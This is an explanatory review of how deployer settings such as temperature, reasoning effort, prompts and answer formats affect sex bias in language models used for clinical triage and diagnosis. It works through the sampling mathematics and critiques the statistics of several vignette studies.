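# How prompts and settings affect sex bias in language models used for clinical support

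## The settings a clinical service controls, and what counts as sex bias

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word, which lets them answer questions, summarise records and suggest diagnoses. Hospitals, triage services and health apps now use general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, for clinical support. In this setting, a model shows sex bias when its output changes with the patient's sex for no medical reason, for example when it gives different advice to a woman and a man with the same chest pain.

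The organisation that puts a model into use, the deployer, usually did not build it and cannot retrain it. The deployer does control the configuration: the model and version, the written instructions, the required answer format, any setting for randomness, and the company through which it reaches the model. If these choices shrink, enlarge or reverse differences between the sexes in the model's answers, a hospital can reduce bias by changing them, but it can also increase bias without noticing. If they have no such effect, the developer has to fix the bias, or models have to be kept out of some decisions.

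### What the model receives

In a hypothetical case, a 54-year-old woman types into her hospital's app that her chest has felt tight for an hour and she feels sick, and asks whether she should come in. The model receives much more than her message.

The provider, the company that built the model, has already shaped its behaviour in training and may add standing instructions that the deployer can't see or edit. The deployer's own standing instructions come next, in the system message, which the patient normally never sees. The hospital might write there that the model is a cautious triage assistant for adults and must send possible emergencies to hospital. Researchers have tested identities like this, such as nurse, cardiologist or assistant, as a separate setting. The app may also insert a line from the patient's account, such as "female, 54", before her own message, so the model receives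 her sex even though she never typed it.

The deployer also sets an answer format, because the hospital's software can't do much with free prose. Suppose the format allows one of four answers: ambulance, emergency department, family doctor, or care at home. For such jobs, OpenAI's reference for developers recommends a JSON schema, a template of named data fields that the output has to fit. The format affects what a test for bias can detect. In free prose, the answers for the woman and for a man might differ only in how strongly each mentions the heart. With four options, that difference would either disappear or become a different recommendation about where to get care. Adding a fifth option, "cannot judge", would let the model abstain, which would again change what the test can detect.

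The last group of settings controls how the model generates text. A model computes a probability for every possible next word and then picks a word; temperature controls how random the pick is. Many newer models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which limits how much intermediate reasoning the model produces before its answer. OpenAI's reference lists seven levels, from "none" to "max".

Temperature is becoming harder to set. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a serving provider that passes customers' requests on to models from many companies, states that Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports temperature and ignores any value a deployer sends. OpenAI's GPT-5 models can return an error instead. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.2 quotes the resulting error message, which states that the model accepts only the default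 of 1. However, a table compiled by users in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". A hospital whose safety policy specifies a low temperature may therefore get an error, or the model may ignore the setting without returning one. The second outcome is worse because the policy still appears to be in force.

The serving provider also affects how a model is configured. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of the two ways of setting reasoning effort on newer Claude models; since then it has passed the value on. A triage app that used that setting could have begun to behave differently on that date with no change to its own code. Model updates can also change how the system message is handled. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it changed how its interface handles the top-level instructions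 field, one of the places where a deployer's standing instructions go. Any finding about a configuration is therefore specific to the model, the provider and the time of testing.

### Size and direction

To test for bias, researchers write or borrow a vignette, a short patient case, and make two versions, called a counterfactual pair, that differ only in the patient's stated sex. An output that changes between the two versions is sex-contingent. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for lists of diagnoses that diverge when only the sex differs. One changed pair is weak evidence of bias, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Researchers have to distinguish any effect of sex from this run-to-run noise.

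Two numbers summarize the results for a set of pairs. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose two versions get different answers. The directional ratio is the number of flips that put the woman at a disadvantage divided by the number that put the man at a disadvantage. Both definitions come from *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of models that rate emergency patients on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. On that scale, the version with the less urgent rating is at a disadvantage.

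Suppose the chest-pain app handles 100 pairs and 12 of them flip, a flip rate of 12%. If six flips send the woman to less urgent care and six send the man, the directional ratio is 6 ÷ 6 = 1. Neither sex is worse off as a group, and a hospital that compared only the average urgency of its female and male patients could find nothing wrong, even though a word that should not have mattered changed the recommended urgency in 12 pairs. If nine flips send the woman to less urgent care and three send the man, the flip rate is still 12%, but the ratio is 9 ÷ 3 = 3, which means the flips disadvantage women three times as often as men.

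A setting can change either the flip rate or the ratio without changing the other. If an instruction cut the flips from twelve to four, three against the woman and one against the man, the flip rate would fall by two-thirds but the ratio would stay at 3. A study would have to report both numbers to show that flips became rarer but still went against the woman more often.

In a small sample, it is hard to tell whether flips favour one direction. If each of 12 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split of nine to three or more uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, a split of 90 to 30 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation and to infer systematic bias from rates above 15%. Those cut-offs are conventions, and measuring the random variation in the same model gives a better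 guide where such a measurement exists.

Identifying the direction of a bias also requires knowing which answer is better for the patient. A less urgent rating for the same heart attack is clearly worse. If one item in a list of five possible diagnoses is swapped, whether the new list is worse depends on what the patient turns out to have. Tsintsiper and colleagues measure how much two such lists overlap, which shows the size of the difference but not its direction.

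### When a difference is justified

Some differences between a model's answers for women and men are medically appropriate. Lower abdominal pain in a young woman raises the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy, which calls for a pregnancy test that no man needs. Treating everyone alike can also do harm. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, describes a University of Lancashire review which found UK guidance on back and neck pain to be "male by default", because it refers only to "people" or "patients" and leaves out hormones, pregnancy and menopause. A model that always gave both sexes the same answer would have the same fault.

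Bias is harder to judge when a patient's sex changes the probability of a diagnosis. The University of Edinburgh's *The heart attack gender gap* describes a newspaper's test of a virtual-doctor app. Given identical heart attack symptoms, the app told men they might be having a heart attack and should go to hospital, but told women they were probably having a panic attack. Its makers replied that the advice was based on probability. That defence deserves an answer, because men do have more heart attacks.

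The defence from probability has two weak points. First, a difference in risk does not always justify different advice. Suppose that a given set of symptoms means a heart attack in 9% of men and 6% of women, and that a service sends in anyone whose risk is above 2%. It should send in both the man and the woman. With a threshold of 7%, it would be right to send in only the man, provided the percentages were sound and the threshold sensible. Second, the odds themselves may be wrong. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,000 invented cases of myocardial infarction (heart attack). It made 93% of the patients men, while the real share in the United States is about 61%. Writing cases is a different task from diagnosing them, but we cannot simply assume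 that the defence holds for a model with such skewed associations. Past records may also undercount heart attacks in women because doctors missed them.

There is no agreed figure for how much sex should change the answer in cases like these. Test designers avoid this problem by choosing cases in which it should not change the answer at all, so any consistent difference counts as bias. Tsintsiper and colleagues wrote 50 vignettes across 44 specialties and checked them against clinical texts and guidelines, so that the same findings called for the same initial work-up in either sex. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, used 19 published teaching cases, including chest pain, headache and cough, that had little or no link to patients' social characteristics. It varied the patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance.

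Young and Matthews started from real emergency records, where such control is harder. They excluded obstetric visits and did not pair another 22 vignettes about pregnancy, the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. They kept ordinary abdominal pain, so some flips in that category could be defensible, most likely where the younger woman gets the more urgent rating. A flip rate from such records is therefore best read as an upper limit on unjustified differences.

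The studies use "sex" and "gender" for nearly the same manipulation. Tsintsiper and colleagues use "sex" for a binary male or female label that reflects sex assigned at birth, as recorded in clinical datasets. Young and Matthews use "gender" because the field in their hospital data has that name. Krieger and colleagues, who swapped "man" and "woman" in notes, also use "gender". All of these experiments change only words in the input, so "sex" here means the male or female status given by those words, not a patient's identity or body. Young and Matthews' main comparison also swaps the first name for one typical of the other sex, so a change in the model's answer there could come from the name, the label or the two together.

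### Grounds for concern

Models learn from text that doctors, researchers and patients wrote, and clinicians have a record of treating women differently from men. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (O'Malley, 2026) reviewed 41 papers from 2018 to 2023. Of 38 studies that looked back through patient records, 33 found a significant difference in treatment between men and women, as did 25 of the 29 that adjusted for several factors at once. These counts don't show which sex was treated worse. Euronews' *Women offered less intensive treatment than men for same conditions* (2026) reports that doctors offered surgery or strong painkillers to women less often than to men.

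The clearest examples come from heart disease. Hospital Healthcare Europe reported that in a national Scottish study of heart attack patients, led from the University of Aberdeen, women were 13% less likely than men to have a blocked artery opened by catheter in hospital, and 9% less likely to receive preventive drugs such as statins afterwards. Montague (2026), in *'Even the test mice are male!'*, traces the habit of attributing women's chest pain to nerves to a late nineteenth-century lecture by the physician William Osler, who taught that pain typical of angina in men was usually "pseudo-angina" in women, with anxiety as its hallmark. These examples are a reason to test models, but they are not evidence about any particular model.

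Tests of the models themselves have increased quickly. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 peer-reviewed studies published up to July 2024. Of these, 22 found demographic bias, and 15 of the 16 that looked at gender found gender bias. Alarming figures like these need careful interpretation.

Some of the studies cover tasks far from patient care, such as writing recommendation letters or the adjectives that Spanish-language models attach to women, and many used models that are now long outdated. Only eight met every applicable quality criterion, and the reviewers warn that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. The figure of 22 in 24 therefore describes published research and is weak evidence of how often a current model misjudges a patient.

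Only seven studies in the review tested a remedy, and four of those used prompt engineering, which means rewording the instructions. Six of the seven reported smaller disparities, though the reviewers say the strategies varied in effectiveness. The prompt studies had aims such as making GPT-3.5's teaching cases more diverse or reducing stereotypes in GPT-3. As the review describes them, none showed that a reworded prompt stops a diagnosis from changing with the patient's sex. A second review, *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025), covered 38 studies and found none that directly assessed deployment bias. This kind of bias arises once a model is in use, which is when a hospital's settings take effect.

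The largest experiment of this period appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, with Mahmud Omar again as first author. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models sometimes changed their advice even though the clinical details stayed the same. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. The study is strong evidence that patient labels can change clinical advice, but weak evidence about sex in particular, because Mount Sinai's account does not compare men with women separately. The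 study also offers an early hint about how configuration affects bias. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

The study by Krieger and colleagues is the closest to the case of the chest-pain patient. They took 50 real notes on cardiovascular patients, made a male and a female version of each, and asked GPT-4o 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses. They then checked how high the actual discharge diagnosis ranked. The ranking differed significantly by sex in 11 of the 50 cases, with the correct diagnosis ranked lower for the woman in eight and for the man in three. For an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, the correct diagnosis had an average rank of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man. Other gaps were tiny, such as 3.06 against 3.03 for coronary artery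 disease. In four of the 11 cases, GPT-4o also repeated Osler's pattern by ranking anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman.

With a hundred repeats, the differences within single cases are fairly reliable. The overall lean is less certain, because a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur by chance about 23% of the time if neither sex were favoured. Krieger and colleagues call their results hypothesis-generating. They also used one model, one prompt, one list format and one temperature (0.7), so their experiment does not show whether a different setting would have narrowed the gap for the woman with the aneurysm.

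## What the mathematics of sampling says temperature can change

Krieger and colleagues tested only one temperature. When a model picks one word from a short list, however, the effect of other temperatures can be calculated, because a single formula links the temperature to the probability of each option.

### The formula

Before each word, a language model computes a score for every word it could write next. (Strictly, models choose tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

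pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of option i, pᵢ is the probability that the model picks it, and T is the temperature. The sum runs over all the options, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose a triage model can answer only "emergency", with a score of 2, or "home", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so "emergency" has a probability of 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or 73%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4 and 2, and the probability of "emergency" rises to 88%.

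Temperature never changes which option is most likely, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, and neither does the rest of the formula. "Emergency" therefore remains the most likely option at every temperature. The other options appear less often as the temperature falls towards 0 and more often as it rises.

For any two options, the formula reduces to a rule about odds, meaning the probability of one option divided by the probability of the other:

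odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Temperature 0.5 squares the odds, and temperature 0.2 raises them to the fifth power.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model reads a case that leaves out the patient's sex and has to guess it in one word. At temperature 1 it picks "female" 70% of the time, so the odds are 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. Lowering the temperature raises these odds without changing the model's scores. At 0.5 the odds are 5.4, and the model picks "female" about 84% of the time. At 0.2 the odds are 69, and it picks "female" about 99% of the time.

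This calculation applies to one case at a time. A model can also answer "female" 70% of the time across many cases by always picking "female" in 70 cases out of 100 and always picking "male" in the other 30. Temperature then has almost no effect, because each answer is already nearly certain. This could be why Tsintsiper and colleagues, who ran a guessing task of this kind, found that temperature had no overall effect on the share of "female" answers.

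In the second example, the prompt includes the patient's sex. At temperature 1, the model recommends emergency care with probability 0.55 for a man and 0.45 for a woman with the same symptoms. The table shows the results at lower temperatures if each answer is an independent draw. The directional ratio assumes that emergency care is right for both patients.

| Temperature | Man's chance of emergency care | Woman's chance | Gap | Same patient, two runs: answers differ | Man and woman: answers differ | Directional ratio |
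|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 49.5% | 50.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 48.0% | 52.0% | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points | 39.3% | 60.7% | 7.4 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0% | 100% | All flips against the woman |

A hospital might lower the temperature so that the same patient gets the same answer each time. This would work, but it would also widen the gap between the sexes from 10 points to 46, and then to 100 at the lowest setting. At that setting, the model makes the same mistake every time, never sending the woman to emergency care.

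This result depends on the two patients falling on opposite sides of 50%. If the model answers "emergency" with probability 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women, the gap is also 10 points at temperature 1. At 0.2 it shrinks to about 1 point, and near 0 it disappears, because "emergency" is the likeliest answer for both. Whether a low temperature raises or lowers the flip rate of a whole service therefore depends on how many of its cases are close enough to 50% for the patient's sex to change the likeliest answer.

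Raising the temperature above 1 narrows the gap in the 55–45 example, to 5 points at temperature 2. However, it moves both patients' probabilities towards 50%, making the model's answers more random, which is unacceptable in triage.

### Longer answers

The formula gives exact predictions only for a single choice. In a longer answer, every word changes the scores for the next one, so a small difference early on can lead to a different text. Choosing the most likely word at each step also doesn't always produce the most likely answer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts a diagnosis with "acute" 60% of the time and otherwise writes "gastritis". After "acute" it continues with "coronary syndrome" 55% of the time and "pancreatitis" 45% of the time. Gastritis is then the most common diagnosis at 40%, followed by acute coronary syndrome at 33% and acute pancreatitis at 27%. Near temperature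 0, the model almost always starts with "acute", so gastritis rarely appears.

Temperature can change which complete answer is most common, even though it can't change which word is most likely at any single step. If the patient's sex shifts the probability of the opening word, a low temperature could make the man's and the woman's answers diverge from the first word, or it could equally make them begin and continue the same way.

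The same difficulty applies to models that reason before they answer. By the time such a model writes "emergency" or "home", its reasoning may have made that word almost certain. Most of the randomness is then in the reasoning, which can run to thousands of words, and the odds rule for two options does not describe it. Only experiments can show how temperature affects these answers.

### Run-to-run noise and the same-sex baseline

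The table also shows that randomness can easily be mistaken for bias. At temperature 1, the man and the woman get different answers 50.5% of the time, but two runs for the same patient also differ 49.5% of the time. For two-option answers, the flip rate exceeds the average rate at which repeated runs for the same patient differ by exactly the square of the gap. The 10-point gap at temperature 1 adds one percentage point (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01), while the 46-point gap at temperature 0.2 adds about 21.

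A test that runs each version once could hardly detect the 10-point gap at temperature 1. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need about 390 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. At temperature 0.2, roughly 15 runs of each would be enough. A pilot at temperature 1 could therefore miss a gap that becomes large when a hospital lowers the setting, so the test has to use the temperature the hospital will use with patients.

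Lists of diagnoses need a different measure. Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number of different items that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A score of 1 means that the lists contain the same items, in any order, and 0 means that they share none. Two five-item lists with four items in common contain six different items, so they score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. With three in common, they score 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. Replacing one of five matching diagnoses therefore lowers the score from 1 to 0.67, however important that diagnosis is. (Tsintsiper and colleagues illustrate the measure with four shared diagnoses out of five and a score of 0.80, which two full five-item lists can't produce.)

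Now suppose a model always lists the same four diagnoses for a patient and chooses the fifth, panic disorder or acid reflux, by a coin toss. Two lists for this patient will match half the time, scoring 1, and differ half the time, scoring 0.67, for an average of 0.83. If the coin toss works the same way for men and women, comparing male and female lists will also give an average of 0.83, and half of the pairs will "diverge by sex" even though sex has no effect.

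Researchers can separate the effect of sex from random variation with a same-sex baseline. They measure how much the man's lists overlap with one another, do the same for the woman's, and then check whether male and female lists overlap less than same-sex lists do. A male–female average of 0.83 points to a real effect if the same-sex average is 0.95, but not if the same-sex average is also 0.83. For single answers, the equivalent baseline is the test-retest rate, which is the share of identical inputs that get different answers when sent twice. The emergency-record experiments include a measurement of this rate.

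Temperature changes this baseline too. If the model at temperature 1 fills the fifth place with panic disorder 70% of the time and acid reflux 30%, two lists for the same patient differ 42% of the time, and their average similarity is 0.86. At temperature 0.2, they differ about 3% of the time, and their average similarity is 0.99. Sampling noise alone could therefore explain why Tsintsiper and colleagues found less overlap between male and female lists at higher temperatures.

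Pooling several runs makes the lists more consistent in some cases. Tsintsiper and colleagues ran each version ten times and kept the five diagnoses with the best median ranks. If a researcher filled the fifth place by majority vote over ten runs, the 70–30 split would produce different lists for the same patient about 18% of the time instead of 42%. The 50–50 split would still produce different lists half the time, because neither diagnosis is more likely to win the vote.

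### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

The formula is undefined at a temperature of exactly 0 because it divides by the temperature. Software normally treats 0 as an instruction to choose the word with the highest score, which should give the same answer every time but may not in practice. In its *Migration guide* for developers, Anthropic warns that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

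A common cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's chips add many terms in parallel and process many customers' requests together, so the order can vary with the load on the service. When two words have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one scores higher, and so change the rest of the answer. Providers can also change their hardware or software between runs.

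Rounding matters only when the top answers are almost equally likely, but in those cases a small effect of the patient's sex can also change the answer. Even at temperature 0, a difference between the answers for a man and a woman may therefore be noise, so a test still needs repeats. Temperature 0 can also hide an effect of sex, because the model gives its most likely answer whether that answer has a probability of 51% or 99%. The probability could fall from 99% to 51% when the patient is changed from a man to a woman, and the answer would stay the same.

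### Which current models still accept a temperature

On most of the leading commercial models, a hospital can no longer choose a low temperature. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists the models that return an error for any temperature other than the default, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Starting with the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic rejects any request that specifies a temperature, even the default and even for older models. A hospital can still set a temperature on an older model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, but only through an earlier version of the interface and with reasoning turned off.

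OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, but the same request returns an error if a deployer sends it directly to Anthropic. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, requests to that model on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock must set temperature to 1.0 or omit it.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers can't set a temperature for those two. When reasoning is on, developers also have to remove the option that returns the probabilities of individual words, so an auditor can't see a 55–45 split directly and has to estimate it from repeated runs.

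A model's default settings can determine whether a request can set the temperature, without the deployer noticing. According to a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when a request leaves out the reasoning setting, but GPT-5.5 does not, because their defaults differ.

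Google still offers the temperature setting, but in March 2026 it strongly recommended leaving it at the default of 1.0 on all Gemini 3 models. Google's main alternative is a thinking level. Its *Gemini thinking* lists the levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash as low, medium and high, with medium as the default.

| Models | Temperature | Reasoning control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Default only; no value accepted in the newest interface version | Effort, five levels; reasoning always available to the model |
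| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Same | Effort, five levels; deployer can turn off reasoning before the answer at "high" or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Same | Effort, five levels; deployer can turn off reasoning at "high" or below |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Effort, without a "none" level |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with effort at "none" | Effort, including "none" |
| Gemini 3 series | Adjustable; Google recommends 1.0 | Thinking level; choices vary by model |

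Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, are an exception. A hospital that runs one on its own computers does the sampling itself and can choose any temperature.

With the temperature fixed at 1, a deployer can't lower it, which would make the answers more consistent but could widen the 10-point gap in the triage example to 100 points. The deployer also needs more repeats to find out whether a gap exists.

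Reasoning effort does not replace temperature. More reasoning gives the model more text to base its answer on, which changes the scores themselves. Effort can therefore change which answer is most likely, which temperature can't do for a single word. It could also move the answers for men and women closer together or further apart, and no formula predicts which.

Effort is also a loose control. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the levels do not carry over from one model to the next. When a request leaves the setting out, Claude Opus 5 runs at "high" and Opus 5.5 runs at "medium", so a hospital that relies on the default gets a lower level when it upgrades.

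Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that, at any given level, Claude also decides for each request whether to reason and how deeply. At "medium" it may skip reasoning on questions that seem simple. The two versions of a counterfactual pair could therefore get different amounts of reasoning under identical settings, for instance if the model treated a woman's chest pain as a simpler problem than a man's. Claude's responses contain a separate block whenever the model has reasoned, so an auditor can count these blocks to check whether it reasons more often for one sex than the other.

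## Vignette experiments on temperature and the option to abstain

The odds rule can't show how many real cases are close enough to an even split for temperature to matter. In February 2026, Tsintsiper and colleagues at Oxford tested this on four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's chat model, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini (which their tables call ChatGPT). They sent each of their 50 vignettes to each model ten times at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

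The first experiment used vignettes with every sign of the patient's sex removed, and the model was told to answer "male" or "female". The second used the same vignettes but also allowed the answer "abstain". The third restored the patient's sex, presented the male and female versions separately, and asked for the five most likely diagnoses in order.

The table gives the main results. Two lists "differ" if at least one diagnosis appears in only one of them. They are "identical" if they have the same five diagnoses in the same order. The remaining pairs had the same diagnoses in a different order.

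| Model | Temperature | "Female" when forced to choose | Abstain / female / male when allowed to abstain | Male and female lists identical | Male and female lists differ | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.2 | 58% | 84 / 12 / 4% | 30% | 54% | 0.78 |
| | 0.5 | 59% | 84 / 12 / 4% | 18% | 66% | 0.73 |
| | 1.0 | 59% | 83 / 12 / 4% | 6% | 80% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 0.2 | 62% | 58 / 22 / 20% | 30% | 62% | 0.75 |
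| | 0.5 | 61% | 58 / 22 / 20% | 28% | 58% | 0.74 |
| | 1.0 | 60% | 57 / 22 / 21% | 12% | 74% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.2 | 36% | 81 / 10 / 9% | 22% | 66% | 0.73 |
| | 0.5 | 37% | 80 / 10 / 10% | 18% | 58% | 0.78 |
| | 1.0 | 38% | 82 / 9 / 8% | 8% | 72% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.2 | 70% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 24% | 62% | 0.76 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 10% | 78% | 0.66 |
| | 1.0 | 72% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 8% | 90% | 0.50 |

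Tsintsiper and colleagues conclude that each model has its own stable bias, which comes from training rather than from temperature or prompt, but the figures support only part of this conclusion.

### Forced guesses of the patient's sex

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 changed no model's share of "female" answers by more than two percentage points. The study still reports an interaction between model and temperature, which would mean that temperature affects some models differently from others.

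That claim rests on a joint test of whether all 12 combinations of model and temperature have the same share. Its chi-squared statistic, a measure of how far the shares differ, is 364.8 on 11 degrees of freedom. A test of the four models alone gives 363.6 on 3. That leaves 1.2 on 8 degrees of freedom for temperature and any interaction together. Chance alone would give about 8 on average, so there is no sign of an interaction here.

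If all 6,000 answers were independent, chance would produce variation as low as 1.2 only about 0.3% of the time. The variation is probably this low because a model tends to give the same vignette the same label each time, at any temperature.

That undermines the study's other significance tests. It reports that all 12 shares differ from 50% with p below 0.0001, but it gets there by counting ten answers to each of 50 vignettes as 500 separate observations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this, because several answers to one question are not independent draws. Miller recommends averaging the repeats first and then working out the uncertainty across questions. Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to this kind of test:

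design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With ten repeats that always agree, ρ is 1, the design effect is 10, and the 500 answers carry no more information than 50. At temperature 0.5, the 95% intervals then become:

| Model | "Female" answers | Interval with 500 independent answers | Interval with an effective sample of 50 |
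|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 55–63% | 45–73% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 57–65% | 47–75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 33–41% | 24–50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 66–74% | 57–83% |

Only GPT-4o mini is still clearly different from half. Gemini is borderline, and the choice of vignettes could easily explain the leans of Claude and DeepSeek, even if the repeats don't agree perfectly. Claude's 59% stops being significant once ρ passes about 0.36, and DeepSeek's 61% once it passes about 0.59.

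The published tables don't give ρ, and it can't be inferred from the flat shares alone. Miller describes a case in which the probability of a given answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Lowering the temperature to 0 moves each probability to 0 or 1, but the average stays at one half. However, Tsintsiper and colleagues describe the labels for psychiatric cases as almost invariant across repeats, which suggests a high ρ. The narrow intervals are enough for describing how these models label these 50 vignettes, but predicting how the models would treat other patients requires the wide ones.

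The differences between models are better supported. GPT-4o mini answered "female" 33 percentage points more often than Gemini on the same vignettes, too large a gap to attribute to chance in a sample of 50. Which sex is guessed more often therefore depends on the model, at least at the extremes. Hospitals choose which model to use, so this difference is also an effect of configuration.

The claims about medical specialties are much weaker. The study reports that the models often labelled cardiology and psychiatry cases female and consistently labelled urology cases male, and it attributes this to clinical stereotypes. But the 50 vignettes cover 44 specialties, so at least 38 specialties have only one vignette. The cardiology result may therefore come from a single invented patient, whose age or symptoms could have prompted the guess. Stereotypes also explain that result poorly, because the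 stereotypical heart patient is a man. GPT-4o followed that stereotype in the heart attack cases it wrote for Krieger and colleagues.

Tsintsiper and colleagues kept the system message fixed, so they can't rule it out as a cause. Their only change to the instructions was to permit abstention, which had a far larger effect than changing the temperature.

### Differences between the diagnosis lists

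At temperature 0.2, the lists for the man and the woman differed by at least one diagnosis in 54% to 66% of vignettes, depending on the model. At 1.0, the range was 72% to 90%. The order of the diagnoses differed less than the contents of the lists. Among diagnoses that appeared in both lists, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) stayed between 0.74 and 0.93.

The study has no same-sex baseline, so these percentages could partly reflect noise. Tsintsiper and colleagues attribute the lower overlap at high temperature to more exploratory sampling. Noise could also explain some of the differences at lower temperatures, but probably less, because pooling ten runs should remove much of it at 0.2. The lower-temperature figures are therefore the study's best evidence that sex affects diagnosis.

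The study compared male and female scores at each of the 12 combinations and found no significant differences, with p-values from 0.12 to 0.97. The test appears, from the study's notes, to compare the number of unique diagnoses. Two sets of lists can contain the same number of unique diagnoses but name different diseases, so the result neither confirms nor rules out an effect of sex.

For each vignette, a researcher could split each sex's ten runs into two sets of five, pool each set into a list, and compare the two lists. This would show how much the lists differ when the patient's sex stays the same, which is the missing baseline for comparing male and female lists pooled in the same way. Tsintsiper and colleagues have published their vignettes and code, so the check needs no new cases.

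Krieger and colleagues ran each version of 50 cases 100 times and found a significant difference between the sexes in 11 cases, or 22%. This is a reason to expect a smaller number than the Oxford lists suggest, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because Krieger and colleagues used another model and measured only how high the correct diagnosis ranked. Still, many of the swaps in the Oxford lists may be noise, or may involve diagnoses that would not change the patient's care.

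A psychiatric study from September 2026 found a clearer difference between the sexes, though it tested only one temperature. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 vignettes about weight loss and restricted eating. Half described textbook anorexia nervosa, and half were ambiguous enough to suggest depression or another eating disorder. A header gave the patient's sex, ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence, and the clinical text stayed identical when one of these changed. Ten model versions from five companies each gave one diagnosis per vignette, with no system message.

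In the clear cases, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia. In the ambiguous ones, they diagnosed anorexia in 17.5% of women and 29.8% of men, and major depression in 37.4% of women and 49.1% of men. Women more often received some other diagnosis. This is the reverse of the human pattern, in which clinicians tend to miss anorexia in men and diagnose depression more readily in women, so nobody could have predicted the direction of the bias from the history of medicine. It's hard to say which sex is worse off, because the ambiguous cases have no agreed diagnosis.

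McCalla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. To check that choice, they sent 192 of the vignettes again, at both 0.0 and 0.1, to eight of the ten model versions, leaving out the two Claude versions because Anthropic had already retired them. The diagnoses agreed 97.5% of the time. Half of these vignettes were clear cases, where disagreement was hardly possible, so agreement on the ambiguous ones could have been as low as 95%. But noise of about 5% would not produce a consistent 12-point gap between women and men.

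Temperatures of 0.0 and 0.1 are almost the same setting, so the check does not show that temperature is unimportant. By the odds rule, a temperature of 0.1 turns a 55–45 lean into 88–12. At the default temperature of 1, the gaps between women and men might be much smaller. A very low temperature also makes all-or-nothing results more likely, such as the study's finding that White women received no diagnosis of major depression in 720 ambiguous cases.

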